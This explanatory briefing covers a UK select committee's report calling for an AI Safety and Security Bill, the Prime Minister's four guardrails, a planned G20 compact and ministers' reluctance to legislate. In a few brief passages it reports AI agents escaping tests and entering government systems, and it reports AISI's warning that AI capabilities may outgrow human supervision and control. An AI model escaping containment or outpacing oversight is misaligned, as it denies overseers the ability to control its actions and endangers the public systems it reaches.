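The panels contradicted each other most clearly on OpenAI. Kokotajlo did not trust it to behave responsibly, while Tom Duff Gordon told MPs an hour later that it took safety "really seriously", LBC reported. Both could be honest, since Kokotajlo was describing a company he had left in 2024 and Duff Gordon was relying on its cancellation of a model a fortnight earlier. The cancellation supports Adler's suggestion that the culture may have changed, but the firing of researchers who allegedly talked about rogue agents suggests that it may not have changed much.

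The former employees and the companies disagreed less about the danger itself than their manner suggested. Lord Booth-Smith agreed that AI could help people to make biological or chemical weapons, and Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. They disagreed about whether it was responsible to carry on regardless. Dwyer had told New York's councillors that no chance of catastrophe was remotely acceptable, but just before that hearing Sam Altman had told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman may have meant scams and hacking rather than extinction, but his remark still fits Kokotajlo's description of the industry's attitude better than Dwyer's answer does.

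A letter from AISI later gave the former employees some support. Andy Burnham read part of it to MPs in late November, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reproduced that part. AISI was far from certain, but it thought that if nothing changed, AI's capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. This was more careful than Kokotajlo's statement and addressed what could happen rather than how reckless anyone had been. AISI's view matters because it tests the models itself and has no shares in the companies or quarrel with them.

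The claim about exit agreements is the best documented of those about OpenAI's conduct, since the company changed course once the terms became public. The claim that it suppressed research still rests on one man's account. Drafts, emails and records of publication decisions could settle it, and the committee has the power to send for papers as well as people. But OpenAI would have those records in California, and Anthropic's refusal in December to hand over the full METR report suggests that OpenAI might refuse too.

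## What followed from the hearing?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. The report listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI and called for a law to close them. Ministers had not formally replied by 6 December, but had made their reluctance to legislate fairly clear. Andy Burnham wanted to agree international principles before he brought in a British bill, and the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that the country could lose access to the best models if it passed a law on testing.

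Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's 11 seats, so Burnham could hardly dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee also tried to make the report attractive to a government that wanted growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade, and calculated from them that Britain's economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of the OECD range, and the bottom gives about £120 billion. Both figures describe what AI might add whatever the safety rules, and the committee's argument for regulation still rested on trust, which is much harder to quantify.

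### The bill and the regulator

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, which should run from 2027 into 2028. According to the Society for Computers and Law, responsibility would fall to three different bodies. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament for the decision. AISI would give them the technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules, with legal powers to:

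- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit a model's deployment
- suspend a service if its risks cannot be controlled.

This arrangement would address one of the difficulties Henry de Zoete faced in October, which was that AISI had no official standard of acceptable risk to test against.

Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee seems to have had in mind cases like the one Charlie Maynard complained about, GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards AISI had been unable to verify.

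The power to pause training is the most ambitious of the four. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of an unreleased prototype, so MPs had good reason to look beyond finished products. But, as Kanishka Narayan had told them in July, the leading companies do not train their models in Britain. A British regulator could keep a finished model off the British market, but it could do very little about a training run abroad unless the developer cooperated.

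The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think that rules aimed at known risks would be enough. It wrote that the government might also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty would cover dangers that nobody thought to list. British employers already have a similar duty to reduce risks to their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, including risks that no regulation names. The disadvantage is that a developer may not learn whether it has done enough until a court decides.

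### From ten questions to ten gaps

The table compares the ten gaps with the subjects of the September letters that became public. The gaps do not match Liam Byrne's ten questions one for one.

| Gap identified in November | Related subject in September | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Whether companies should decide which models need testing | Ministers would decide |
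| No legal power to get access to models | AISI's access to models and training data | Training data became less prominent |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Independent testing | Very little |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | None directly | New |
| No compulsory safety assessment before deployment | Compulsory testing before release | Applies to designated high-risk systems |
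| No compulsory incident reporting | Compulsory incident reporting | Near misses became an explicit part of it |
| No power to restrict or halt a system | What would make a company stop | A regulator could order it to stop |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None directly | New |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Executives' personal responsibility | The emphasis moved to companies and supply chains |
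| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None directly | New |

Three of the gaps concern compulsory testing, which was one subject in September. Byrne had asked whether companies should decide which of their models were powerful enough to need independent tests. MPs heard evidence that companies set and judge their own thresholds, and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access.

OpenAI had already told MPs that incident reporting should be mandatory. The Society for Computers and Law says the committee also found existing reporting arrangements fragmented.

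The committee seems to have made the personal responsibility of executives less of a priority. It is not one of the ten gaps, and the main proposals on liability concern who is responsible along the supply chain and how injured people get redress. The proposed criminal offences would deter harmful misuse and "activities that enable it". They might cover a reckless developer, but they fall well short of the banking rules that hold a named manager to account. The committee did not publicly explain the change, but it may have decided that there was no point in punishing executives for breaking rules that did not yet exist.

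Byrne's question about a "race to the bottom" led to a separate chapter on Britain's international role. With the November report, which it described as the first in a series, the committee issued a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

The three new gaps come from what MPs had learned that autumn. The concern with internal use arose because AI agents had escaped from tests and got into government systems. The gap on irreversible releases reflects the committee's worry about cheap Chinese open-weight models. The gap on whistleblowers came from the former employees on the first panel, though the committee gave it only about a page.

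Those former employees probably also influenced the report's most sweeping statement, that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. In support, the committee cited a few answers from early in its oral evidence. The statement is a judgement by well-informed people rather than a measurement. The committee had better evidence for its other claim, that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access or action, because officials had admitted this and AISI had already missed a model.

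### The Prime Minister's four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the select committee chairs, including Byrne. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Nobody had identified them, and there was no evidence that they had taken personal data.

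He also read out parts of AISI's letter about the growing risks. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, but that it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any people involved (what researchers call recursive self-improvement). Burnham was more emphatic, saying that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press, and that the world was at a "tipping point".

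He told MPs that the "tipping point" was where AI might turn from a force for good into a cause of significant harm. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, he used the phrase for the moment when AI could improve itself without human direction. People already disagree about whether AI does more harm than good, but AISI does not know whether AI will ever improve itself unaided.

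Burnham then proposed four guardrails for countries to agree on. The table compares them with the committee's nearest proposals.

| Burnham's guardrail | The committee's nearest proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Controls on training and internal use, and a regulator that can pause or suspend a system | Burnham left open who would step in, and with what legal power |
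| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | The committee wants a duty in British law |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Legal access to models, independent verification and an assessment before deployment | Burnham did not make a release depend on the result |
| AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Criminal offences for misuse, and safeguards for irreversible releases | Burnham described an aim and the committee suggested some means |

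The two lists are closest on incident reporting and independent checks, which were both in Byrne's September questions. Burnham's guardrails leave out liability, whistleblowers, any power to forbid a release, and thresholds of acceptable risk, although technical standards could eventually supply some of those thresholds. 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

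Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. This is much the same as the voluntary system that the committee wanted to replace, except that he also offered AISI's expertise to other governments, which could find it useful. The Associated Press reported that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, and most countries presumably spend less.

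Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Narayan had been mainly responsible for AI until then, and Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a seat in the Cabinet. He was now "extremely relieved" that he had, Nation.Cymru reported. A Cabinet committee cannot make law either, but it can settle disputes between departments. This matters because one department runs AISI and another represents business.

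### Manchester before Westminster

Burnham wants the G20 group of the world's largest economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

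The committee had supported international cooperation but said that pursuing it must not delay safeguards at home. If ministers waited until after the summit to start drafting a bill, they would probably have a few months of the next session left to introduce it. Even if they did, Parliament would be unlikely to pass it before the middle of 2028.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Foreign companies build most of the models, so rules that Britain agreed with their home governments would be easier to enforce than rules it wrote alone. A British law passed in 2027 might also need changing once other countries agreed on different rules. The G20 is a better forum than most for such an agreement because it includes both the United States and China. Nation.Cymru reported in September that neither country had supported the Finnish-led declaration in favour of compulsory testing before release.

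But it works by consensus, and Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails altogether, so any text he would sign is likely to be weaker than what the committee proposed. In September Burnham said he would assure the president that he was looking for a "sweet spot" on regulation. On 30 November Burnham did not specify whether the compact would be legally binding.

The committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, by 18 February 2027, and to name the responsible ministers, the negotiating priorities and the milestones. It wants the objectives to include cooperation on access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, and an assessment of whether to seek a convention or treaty. Burnham's announcement met some of these requests early. It gave the negotiations a leader and a final date, and two of his guardrails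 cover incident reporting and independent checks.

### What ministers offered in the meantime

Narayan had kept the possibility of a law open throughout the autumn. Byrne wrote to him on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation, and apparently asked about a letter on the subject that Narayan was said to have sent to Cabinet colleagues. Narayan replied that he had sent no such letter, and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

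In a speech on 12 October, the day before the hearing, Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told the companies to listen when their scientists warned of serious dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Narayan had no power to enforce that last request, though the committee's regulator could have done so.

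Ministers did press on with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would make the organisations it covers report serious attacks, with bigger fines for those that cut corners, but it places no such reporting duty on AI developers. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had alarmed the Prime Minister, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should also cover government services. The bill therefore might not have applied to that attack.

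The government also set aside £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The committee had argued that AI safety cannot be managed without the right skills, and some of this spending directly addresses that concern. However, 10 Downing Street did not say how much would go to AISI.

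Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack made their first one unusable. Richard Horne, who runs the National Cyber Security Centre, said he did not have a second account.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested in a speech on 5 December that AI developers must allow independent testing of their models. The next day, the BBC asked Reynolds whether the government could change the law to require it. He replied that such a law would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost access to frontier models as a result, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought having rules and "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He preferred being prepared, working with partners, and having British firms with their own AI capabilities.

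Reynolds heads the department that Byrne's committee oversees, so his answer is the best available guide to how ministers will respond to the proposed bill. He repeats the argument Narayan made in July, but more bluntly.

The risk he described is real, because a company caught between a British duty and an American request would probably obey Washington.

But the argument applies mainly to compulsory testing, and much less to incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The voluntary system has also not reliably secured the access Reynolds wants to keep, since AISI missed Mythos 5.1. Nor did the committee hold the view he objected to, that "you can pass a law and these risks will go away". Its members had written that no single approach was sufficient and had also asked for an international convention.

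### Reactions outside government

None of the four companies is known to have answered the November report directly. Dario Amodei came closest to its subject that month in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for AI legislation. According to IBTimes UK, these include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. They overlap a good deal with the committee's proposals, so it is harder to claim that every leading developer would resist such a law.

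On the day Burnham addressed MPs, Amodei also said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. The committee's regulator could order a similar pause, but Anthropic chose the timing and length of this one itself, and will decide for itself whether the model is ready.

Some people thought the government and the committee were both asking for too little. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called for a moratorium on further training and warned that governments' failure to act could lead to human extinction within a few years. Sir Ed Davey had already proposed a treaty to pause work on superintelligence and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The committee's regulator could pause training runs it considered high-risk,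 but would let the rest continue.

The press paid more attention to Burnham than to the committee. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected several views. According to the Financial Times, AI had been "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough, in UnHerd, wrote that only the cyberattack and AISI's letter had made Burnham "truly exercised" about it, and that the delay reflected poorly on him. Ough suggested that Britain could gain influence by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That might well give ministers more to bargain with in Manchester, but it would also promote open-weight models, which the committee wants to control more tightly because they can't be recalled once released.

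### When is a formal reply due?

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so this reply is due by 18 January 2027. Replies often take longer. The same committee published a report on relations with the European Union on 22 June 2026 and received the government's reply on 14 October, almost four months later, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026) records. That reply may have been unusually slow because of a change of Prime Minister and the summer recess. The committee then took five weeks to publish it. If the AI reply took as long to arrive, MPs would receive it in mid-March 2027, about a month after the date by which they wanted the G20 objectives.
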